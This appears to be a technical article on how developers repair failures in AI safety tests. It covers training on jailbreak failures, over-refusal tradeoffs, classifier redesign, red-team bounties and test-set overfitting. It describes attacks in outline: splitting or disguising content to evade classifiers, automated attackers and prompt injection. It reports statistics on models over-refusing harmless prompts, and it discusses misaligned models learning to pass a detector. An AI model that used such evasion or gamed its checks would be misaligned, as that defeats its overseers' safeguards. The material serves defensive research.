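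Because refusing everything would earn a perfect safety score, Kim and Kumar mix in harmless prompts and reward helpful answers to them. For the phishing fixture, the harmless prompt could be the bank customer's question. They also reward the model for considering the harmful reading of a prompt in its reasoning, as long as the final answer is safe. In their tests, existing models rarely considered the harmful reading, and when they did, their answers tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar first used a single reward for the reasoning and answer, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts got worse. Rewarding the two parts separately gave a better balance between safety and avoiding over-refusal, though this was in a small model of 1.5 billion parameters.

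Wallace and colleagues use a rubric to score how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. They discard attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation or similar change, because the answer would give the user nothing new. For prompt injection, they also check whether the model finished the user's task, so a refusal doesn't count as success.

### Training on a model's own hardest failures

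Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested the supervised method on two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They took 5,000 attack prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and had each model answer every prompt 64 times. Three guardrail classifiers voted on each answer. A prompt's harmful rate is

hr(p) = (answers that at least two classifiers judged harmful) / 64.

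On the 8B model, 2,607 attack prompts never produced a harmful answer in 64 tries, and five always did. The researchers dropped both groups, because the first had no failures to correct and the second had no safe answers to train on. The remaining 2,388 prompts, nearly half of the total, produced a harmful answer at least once, though more than half of them did so less than 10% of the time. The researchers ranked these prompts by how often they produced harmful answers, kept the top half, and fine-tuned the model to give one of its own safe answers to each.

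For comparison, they trained other versions on a random half of the same prompts, or on an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts. They also trained two mixed versions, alternating the attacks with harmless prompts that were written like attacks and paired with helpful answers. Figures in the table are percentages. The attacks and attack-like harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak's test set.

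| Training | 8B: attack success | 8B: attack-like harmless prompts refused | 8B: ordinary harmless prompts refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: attack-like harmless prompts refused | 3B: ordinary harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts only | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
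| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Training on attacks alone cut the attack success rate from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%. It also made the models refuse more harmless prompts that looked like attacks. Across WildJailbreak and a second test set, these refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Mixing harmless prompts into the training data lowered them to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller, still above the original rates, while the attack success rate rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

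In the mixed versions, training on the hardest half of the failures gave lower attack success than training on a random half, but more wrongful refusals of attack-like prompts. Training directly on a regression suite is closer to training on the hardest half, because a library of confirmed failures consists largely of prompts that are hard for the developer's model.

The version trained only on ordinary harmless prompts shows the effect of fine-tuning alone. On the 3B model, it cut attack success from 20.1% to 11.8%, so training on attacks can't account for the whole improvement. On the 8B model, it weakened the existing refusals, raising the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from 1.1% to 6.8%.

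On the second set of attacks, the 8B model trained on the random half with harmless prompts failed 4.4% of the time, up from 3.2% before training, although Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed models' failure rates remained well below the originals' on all three safety tests. The three classifiers that selected the training answers also graded the results, so a model could have learned to satisfy those classifiers in particular. The paper reports one training run for each version, and only on Llama models.

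### What the harmless examples have to look like

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already measured this downside in 2024, for one kind of rewording that the model had failed to refuse. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 requests reworded this way, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and tested it on other harmful requests with the same kind of rewording. They kept the number of refusals constant and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the mix from roughly 900 to 19,300. They counted an attack as successful if any of 20 tries worked.

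| Refusals as a share of the training data | Attack success rate | Borderline harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model easily learned to refuse the rewording. Choosing a row is harder for the developer, because the one with few wrongful refusals still lets through about a quarter of the attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve this tradeoff. The kind of data probably matters too, because ordinary conversations give a model little practice at telling harmless borderline questions from harmful ones.

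Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, built the WildJailbreak collection to supply that practice. It contains 262,000 prompts with replies, and the prompts are of four kinds: direct harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests in the same disguises. The researchers fine-tuned a base Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 300,000 general examples, then compared versions that were also trained on different parts of the collection.

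| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Attack-like harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only, direct and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

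Training a model to refuse direct requests did little to make it refuse disguised ones, and a model trained to refuse only disguised requests still answered a fifth of the direct ones. Including harmless examples reduced over-refusal the most, cutting refusals from 136 to four of the 250 attack-like harmless prompts in the test. The model's scores on general ability stayed about the same.

Gupta and colleagues took their harmless examples from the same collection, but their best model still refused 30% of such prompts. Jiang and colleagues used 50,000 examples of each kind, about forty times as many, and started from a base model with no existing safety training that the new training could disrupt. Neither group tested which difference mattered, but together their results suggest that heavy over-refusal comes from small or one-sided training sets and that refusal training can avoid it. A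 developer with a few dozen failures is closer to Gupta and colleagues' situation.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for why resemblance matters. During training, a model comes to associate refusal with words and phrases that are common in harmful prompts, even when those words are harmless on their own. "Drop", "inject" and "execute" can signal an attack but are also everyday terms in database work. The method extracts these triggers from the harmful training data and writes harmless examples that contain them. On a Llama 2 model, these examples kept wrongful refusals much lower than a general instruction dataset did, and the model also became safer on harmful prompts. For the phishing fixture, useful harmless examples would mention banks, customers and urgent emails, and some would be set inside stories.

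### Repeating the cycle

Developers usually train on failures in rounds, because the repaired model has different weaknesses. Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle for the Phi-3 models is an early published example. In each round, the developers assembled safety data, trained several candidate models, benchmarked them, and gave the best candidates to a separate red team. They turned the red team's findings into supervised examples or preference pairs, whichever worked better, and mixed them with general data for the next round.

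After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful replies, on average, to a set of the red team's prompts. The red team's findings had also guided the training, so the drop is better evidence that Microsoft fixed known faults than that the models could resist new attacks. Later that year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their rewording on Phi-3-mini and got harmful replies to 82 of 100 requests within 20 tries per request, compared with 6 when they asked directly.

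Microsoft also measured wrongful refusals on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Phi-3-medium refused 31 of them, while Llama-3-Instruct, a model about half its size, refused six and also refused slightly more of the harmful prompts. Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too, but how many more clearly depends on how the developer trains the model.

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated the cycle with a red-team model that learns alongside its target. Both began as Llama-3-8B without Meta's safety training. In each of three rounds, the red-team model wrote 25,000 attacks, the target answered each five times, and a classifier labelled the answers. The researchers trained the target with DPO on 2,000 pairs of safe and harmful answers, mixed with 7,000 or 14,000 general pairs. They also trained the red-team model on pairs, with successful attacks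 preferred.

On a fixed test set, the success rate of attacks on the target model fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, 10.9% and 7.0% over three rounds of DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did much worse, with a rate of 67.9% after one round, slightly above the untrained model's, and 32.9% after two. Diao and colleagues attribute the difference to the harmful answers, which supervised fine-tuning never uses. Training in rounds also helped, since a single run on all three rounds of data left the rate at 26.8%.

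Over the rounds, the target model wrongly refused fewer of 300 harmless prompts written in the style of attacks, even though the safety pairs contained no benign counterparts. This differs sharply from Gupta and colleagues' result. The large share of general data may be one reason. Preference pairs may be another, since the supervised version showed no similar improvement. But the target also started out much weaker. Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 5.5%, was still safer on the fixed test set than the SEAS model after three rounds, although it refused more harmless prompts.

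The red-team model improved at least as fast as the target. These are its success rates at each stage:

| | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original red-team model | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

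The final target was very safe against the original attacker, but against an attacker trained for the same number of rounds as the target, it failed more often than the original target did at the start. A developer who reported only the top row would miss this higher failure rate.

OpenAI runs a similar contest on a far larger scale. GPT-Red, its automated attacker, used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the patterns in small collections of attacks. They train GPT-Red against many targets because, with only one, it tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and reports that fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 in one test of prompt injection.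 OpenAI measured this with its own attacker, and the result mostly concerns agents obeying hidden instructions, which is a different failure from answering a harmful question.

### Speed, reversibility and side effects

A classifier is faster to update than the answering model, since fixes to the model usually wait for the next training run. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor retrained its classifier for six threats between April and June 2026. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the models had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the claude.ai app gives the model, and was still working on a fix in training. The new prompt helps people who use the app, but businesses that build on the model write their own prompts, so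 they need the fix in the model's weights.

Small updates can be quicker. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned on fewer than 1,300 attacks, although finding them took 320,000 answers from each model. They trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original model intact. A developer can remove an adapter as easily as an old classifier. A developer can undo a fix made in a full training run only by returning to an earlier model and losing that run's other improvements. A company that publishes its weights can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

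The side effects of a bad classifier update are easier to find, because the classifier can only block or allow. Changing the model's weights can affect any answer, including refusals that used to work, as happened with the 8B model in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Large developers may be able to limit the damage. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, though these results come from the company's own tests. A developer with a smaller budget could block a new attack with the classifier first, then collect enough failures and benign counterparts to justify changing the model.

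## The case for repairing the cause instead of training on the example

A developer can train on a failed prompt without finding out why it failed. Suppose a bug causes a guardrail classifier to receive only the last message of each conversation. Without the story before it, the last message of the phishing fixture looks harmless, so the classifier lets it through. If the developer trains the classifier to block messages like that one, the fixture will pass. But the bug will remain, other attacks spread over several messages will still work, and the classifier will have learned to block people writing ordinary stories.

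A safety test may fail because of a fault in the policy, the training data, the information the classifier receives, the score at which it blocks, or the surrounding software. Adding training examples fixes only some of these faults. It can make the others harder to notice, because the test that revealed them now passes.

### Diagnosing a failure

A developer can look for the fault by working through these questions in order.

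| Question | Fault | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the classifier run, and did it receive the whole conversation? | If not, a software bug | Fix the code and add a test of the complete system |
| Do two reviewers, working separately from the written policy, agree that the reply breaks it? | If not, an unclear policy | Rewrite the clause and correct the fixtures that depend on it |
| Does the classifier also miss the same request in plain words? | If so, probably a missing category | Add the category to the written rules and generate training data for it |
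| Did the classifier's score fall just short of the blocking threshold? | If so, possibly a badly set threshold | Move the threshold and measure the effect on harmless traffic |
| Could a careful person recognise the harm from only what the classifier received? | If not, missing context | Change what the classifier receives |

If none of these faults is present, the classifier had a clear rule and enough information but still misjudged the case. In that case, more training examples are the right repair.

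Bugs come first because they make the later answers unreliable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that bugs in the infrastructure around Anthropic's classifiers created effective jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). They recommend testing the whole system, since a configuration error can disable even a perfect classifier.

A developer who asks the policy question may find that they are about to retrain the wrong classifier. Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block. It includes phishing that delivers malware, but leaves out fraud with no malware or other cyber element. If the email in the phishing fixture only asks customers for their bank details, the cyber classifier correctly did not block it, and the developer should check whether another classifier covers fraud.

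A policy can also change after a developer stores a fixture. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but sees a benefit in allowing the search once many models can do it. A fixture correctly labeled "block" today could therefore be wrong a year later. An engineer can correct the label in a minute, but a classifier trained on it would need retraining.

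Whether lowering the threshold makes sense depends on how far the score fell short. If the classifier blocks at 0.80 and the phishing conversation scored 0.78, a slightly lower threshold would catch it. If the conversation scored 0.05, a threshold low enough to catch it would probably block a lot of harmless traffic too. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless and low-risk requests to be surer of stopping dangerous ones. It calls this band the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

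The developer can test a diagnosis before relying on it. If the bug in the opening example is the real fault, fixing it without any training should also improve results on other fixtures that spread an attack over several messages, including those on unrelated subjects. If only the phishing fixture's result improves, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

### Answering a failure by editing a rule

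When the fault is a missing category or a badly drawn boundary, the developer can change the rules used to generate the training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic developed this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), mainly to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They start with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should block or allow. A language model writes example prompts and replies for each kind. Models then rewrite the examples in other languages and styles, including those of known attacks, and the researchers train the classifiers on the results.

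For the phishing fixture, a developer might find that the rule against deceptive messages doesn't mention fiction. A revised rule could forbid a usable phishing email even when a character in a story writes it, but allow stories in which someone falls for a fraud. Rerunning the process would produce both harmful and harmless examples about banks, parcel deliveries, tax refunds and any other subjects the language model generates. Unlike variants of an observed attack, examples written from a rule can cover requests that no attacker has tried yet.

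Kumari reports Anthropic's own figures for the method in *Explained*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%.

Even with a written rule, a classifier may not learn exactly where the boundary lies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could generate data aimed at the intended boundary and include examples more like real traffic. Editing a rule also can't help if the classifier never receives the information needed to apply it.

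### Changing what the classifier receives

The main fault in Anthropic's first system, which used two classifiers, was missing information. One classifier read the user's prompt, and the other read the model's reply without the prompt. In further testing, attackers got past them by splitting up harmful content or disguising it. Splitting it up could make the prompt look harmless to the first classifier, and the second sometimes couldn't interpret a disguised reply without the prompt.

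The researchers could have trained both classifiers on these attacks. But if a reply makes sense only alongside its prompt, more examples of such replies won't supply the missing prompt. A classifier trained on them might just learn to block odd-looking text.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context each time. They found that their existing prompt classifier did this well, so they did not train it specially for the new role. This supports repairing the cause, because the repair changed the classifier's input without adding the new attacks to its training data.

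Anthropic then paid outside red-teamers to attack this system and its successors, with maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Each participant looked for one technique that would work on eight forbidden questions about weapons. The researchers counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They called it universal if it got all eight answered at that level.

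| System | Model it protected | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Universal techniques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

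### How strong the comparison is

The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by more than half after the change, from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000. But these are small numbers. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries in this comparison, so if the two systems were equally easy to break, it should have had about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

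Σ<sub>k=0..2</sub> C(15, k) × 0.245<sup>k</sup> × 0.755<sup>15−k</sup> ≈ 0.25,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 15. A result at least this favourable would therefore appear about a quarter of the time even if the redesign had achieved nothing. A 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from about a twentieth of the old rate to about twice the old rate.

All three later systems use exchange classifiers, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their true rate were the same as the old system's, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. That is better evidence for the new design, although the later systems also changed other things. Both calculations treat the vulnerabilities as independent, but one skilled participant might find several related ones.

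The old system also received three times as many queries as the exchange classifier. Rates per query are comparable only if late queries are no more likely to succeed than early ones, and red-teamers presumably improve with practice. The four universal techniques against the old system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100, which suggests a real improvement. However, participants reported these hours themselves, and a single case is weak evidence of the typical time.

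The two systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because the earlier research found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. The old system checked replies with a smaller model, which is a more serious complication. The new system's exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which made the system about 50% more expensive to run. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a more capable classifier. Testing the same Haiku model on replies without their prompts would have separated the effect of context from the effect of model size.

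### Setting a threshold from past attacks

To reduce compute, the researchers built a two-stage cascade. A small exchange classifier checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger exchange classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers another check. It uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The total is therefore roughly 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything.

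The researchers used different kinds of data to set the thresholds for the two stages. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in earlier red-teaming, and the second stage's to flag 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat if that classifier worked alone.

A developer with a regression suite can do the same. Suppose the suite holds 1,000 successful attacks and the first classifier should pass at least 98% of them to the second. The developer runs the first classifier on all 1,000, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 21st, so that only the 20 attacks below it go unflagged. If the second classifier catches 95% of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. The first threshold has to be so low because improving the second classifier cannot recover attacks that the first one misses.

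Setting the threshold this way uses stored failures without training on them, but those attacks can no longer independently test the first stage. It flags 98% of them because the developer chose a threshold that would. New attacks may score lower, so the developer needs fresh ones to measure how many the first stage misses.

In the final system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier as the first stage. The probe is a simple calculation on the numbers that the answering model produces internally while it writes, so it adds almost no cost. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final score for those conversations is

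0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The whole system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the original exchange classifier.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal technique. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal technique for the two-stage cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and much effort. The zeros in the table therefore apply only to the bounty programme, and a determined expert may do better.

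Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and say that regular human red-teaming remains essential. Test data influenced the design in one of their own experiments, where they combined pairs of classifiers using the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. This biases the results in favour of the combinations. The effect was probably small for their best pair, the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

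### Which failures to repair first

A regression suite can contain more failures than a developer has time to diagnose. The attack success rate counts every failure equally, so a developer could lower it by fixing ten trivial failures while a dangerous one remained. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework to help developers set priorities.

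Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a framework with four scores, each from 0 to 3. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

| | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
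| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, ease of finding and ease of use measure likelihood, and the four scores together produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use, but that offers nothing beyond existing tools, goes to the developer's ordinary processes. One that gives an attacker nearly the full ability of an unguarded model deserves attention sooner, even if it is hard to find.

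A failure can become less severe as other tools improve. Anthropic, which proposed a similar scale in July 2026, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated highly. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would rate zero. A developer who stores a severity rating with a fixture therefore needs to date the rating and review it periodically.

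Anthropic's draft also lets reviewers raise a rating when no fix is likely soon, or when an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another that hasn't been fixed. The first reason matters to a developer choosing between retraining and redesign, because faults that need a redesign would stay at the bottom of the list if engineers always made the quickest repairs first.

Both scales rate the attack that someone found, but the underlying fault may allow a worse one. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two of the attacks on their first system reduced the model's own abilities. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options, so the first attack left the model with little of its scientific ability. A reviewer might reasonably give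 that attack a low score for capability gain. The researchers were still concerned, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that someone could find a third that did less damage to the model's answers.

Severity also depends on where the model runs. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, not just by the technique. A jailbreak that produces a rude reply in a chatbot could expose customer records if the same model has access to a company's database.

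The Forum is taking comments on its draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. A developer would also need a different scale for failures outside cybersecurity, such as harmful replies about self-harm.

### Redesign is slow and still needs examples

The main objection to repairing causes is that an attack keeps working while engineers design the repair. About a year passed between *Constitutional Classifiers* and the paper on its successor. The work done in that year also greatly reduced compute use, so the exchange classifier alone would have taken less time. Even so, retraining appears much faster, since a round at Sangfor takes about 16 hours.

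A redesign also depends on examples. Anthropic's researchers learned that their classifiers lacked context when red-teamers broke them, and they needed stored attacks to set the cascade's first threshold. The exchange classifier also benefited from earlier training, because when a model began to reassemble split content in its reply, the text often resembled disguises that the prompt classifier had already learned to block. With different training data, the same change of input might have achieved much less.

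Checking a redesign takes still more examples when failures are rare. The old system had about 19 serious vulnerabilities per million queries. Red-teamers would need to send roughly two million queries to each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. Few developers could run tests that large, so most would have to rely on smaller tests against stored attacks, which can show whether a known weakness is gone but reveal less about new ones.

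A developer who has retrained the classifier as a stopgap should test the eventual repair with a version of the classifier that never received that training. If that version blocks the attack, the repair works by itself. If the attack gets through, the repair hasn't fixed the fault, and the stopgap training was hiding it.

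## The case for keeping failures out of training

A fixture is useful because its result predicts how a system will handle attacks that nobody has recorded yet. If a system passes the phishing fixture without having been trained on it, that is some evidence that it would also refuse other requests for fraud hidden inside a story. A pass is much weaker evidence of this after the system has been trained on the fixture.

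The case for keeping failures out of training is that they are harder to replace than training data. A language model can generate a thousand training examples from one attack, but red-teamers can need well over a thousand hours to find one new serious attack on a strong system, as they did in Anthropic's bounty programme.

### How a fixture leaks

Training on the fixture itself is the most obvious leak. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that ordinary training measurements can't expose it, because the loss falls and the test score rises just as they would after a real improvement. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits of an AI agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements nobody had given it. Its predecessor never did this. The agent kept following the requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

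*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes recalculating a score with every leaked item marked wrong. Suppose a system passes 190 of 200 fixtures, including 58 of the 60 it trained on. Its score falls from 95% to 66%, which is too low, since the system might have passed many of those 60 without training on them. Leaving them out gives 132 of 140, or 94%, which is a better estimate if the 60 were no easier or harder than the rest.

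A fixture also leaks when the developer trains on variants generated from it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as contamination, as well as exact copies. Developers often look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test, but *SHELF* (2026) cites research in which this check failed to detect that a model had been trained on rewritten test items. It would usually miss generated variants too, because they change the wording and keep the strategy. Developers therefore need to record which fixture each training example came from.

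The least visible leak comes from choosing between candidate fixes by their scores on the same fixtures. No fixture enters the training data, but the choice favours whichever candidate happens to suit those fixtures. Sangfor's release gate appears to have this leak.

### The best of twenty

Suppose a developer trains twenty classifiers that are equally good, each catching 80% of all attacks, and tests them on 200 fixtures. The standard error of each score is

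√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of twenty scores is about 1.87 standard errors above the average. The top-scoring classifier will therefore get about 85%, and the developer will report a five-point improvement that doesn't exist. On 200 fresh fixtures, the same classifier would score 80% on average.

With 100 candidates, the best would score about 87%. With 2,000 fixtures instead of 200, the best of twenty would score less than 82%. The bias also shrinks when candidates tend to pass and fail the same fixtures, as versions of one classifier usually do. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the best of twenty would score just under 84%.

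Choosing by score still helps when the candidates really differ. Suppose their true detection rates also vary around 80%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The best of twenty would then score about 87.5% but truly catch about 83.7%, so the developer would have found a better classifier but overstated its advantage over the average by a factor of two. This is why developers use a development set repeatedly to choose between fixes and keep a separate, sealed test set that they run rarely to estimate performance on new attacks.

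### How far a test set can be reused

The damage from repeated testing depends on whether earlier scores influence later candidates. If the developer settles on all k candidates before seeing any score, the probability that any of their scores on n independent fixtures misses the true rate by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 20 candidates, about 330 fixtures are enough to keep every score within ten points of its true value with 95% confidence, and 2,000 candidates need only about 560.

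This guarantee fails when the developer uses each score to design the next candidate. A developer who keeps every small change that raises the score will keep some that merely suit the fixtures, and their effects can add up. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit many classifiers and see a public score for each. It shows that under the system used by Kaggle, a competition website, the worst-case error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 20 submissions to 2,000 would multiply it by ten.

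Their alternative, the Ladder, gives entrants less feedback:

1. The organiser records the best published error rate so far, R, and chooses a step size, η.
2. When a new classifier arrives, the organiser measures its error rate on the test set.
3. If that rate is below R − η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, publishes it and makes it the new R.
4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes R again, so the entrant learns only that the new classifier wasn't clearly better.

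If the current classifier misses 20% of attacks and the step is five points, a candidate that misses 17% is reported as missing 20%, while one that misses 14% is reported as missing 15%. A candidate can still clear the step by luck. If twenty candidates all had a true miss rate of 20% and their errors were independent, at least one would clear the step about 44% of the time. A ten-point step would almost eliminate such mistakes but would also hide a real improvement of eight points. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically and publishes a new score only when the improvement is statistically significant.

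With high probability, the published rate provably stays within a constant times (log(kn)/n)<sup>1/3</sup> of the lowest true error rate among the k classifiers, however the entrant uses the feedback. No method can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times (log k/n)<sup>1/2</sup>, even if the entrant chooses every classifier in advance.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) take a different approach with an algorithm called Thresholdout. It compares a classifier's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the scores roughly agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores once the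 budget runs out.

To answer m questions within τ of the truth, with probability at least 1 − β, Thresholdout needs a held-out set whose size is of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))},

where B is the budget. The guarantee lasts until the training score has misled the developer B times. Because m appears only inside logarithms, the developer can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

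Dwork and colleagues also prove a simpler rule that explains why limiting feedback helps. If all the feedback from a test set fits into b bits, the chance that a later conclusion is wrong grows by a factor of at most 2<sup>b</sup>. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts amount to ten bits, which gives a factor of about 1,000. Twenty exact scores out of 200 could amount to 153 bits, and a list of which fixtures failed could reveal 200 bits in a single run. A developer who wants to reuse a test set should therefore report as little as possible about individual fixtures.

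Few regression suites are large enough for the formal guarantees. For twenty classifiers and a ten-point margin at 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's full inequality requires about 28,000 fixtures, and Thresholdout's published constants require more than a million. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary use may cause much less overfitting. When Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle competition, they found that little overfitting had occurred in the first place, and the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

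A bigger problem for safety testing is that the Ladder and Thresholdout bounds above both assume the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the developer wants to predict. Fixtures from one attack family tend to pass or fail together. If 200 fixtures came from ten families of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, they would give only as much information as about 30 independent fixtures, and the standard error would rise from 2.8 points to 7.3. Adaptive attackers also change the distribution by abandoning methods that stop working, so even a carefully protected test set that gives an accurate estimate for past attacks can give a poor one for future attacks.

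Teams that share a test set can weaken the protection further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the sample the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. Five teams at one company, each with its own Ladder, could increase the required sample in the same way if they exchanged results.

### Selecting with a test and training on it

MacDermott argues in a LessWrong post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), that using a fixture for selection is no reason to train on it too, even if choosing by score also leaks information. His example concerns misaligned models, which have goals their developers didn't intend. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that a misaligned model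 needs only a small change to its weights to pass.

If the developer trains models to pass the test, MacDermott expects that nearly all the misaligned ones will learn to pass. A pass then says almost nothing, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and trains another by a randomly chosen method, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

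Selecting a model by its test results exerts less pressure toward passing the test than training on the test does, because selection is limited to models that already exist, whereas training adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the result. Choosing one of twenty candidates transfers at most 4.3 bits of information about the test (log<sub>2</sub> 20). Training uses the test's content at every step and can change billions of weights.

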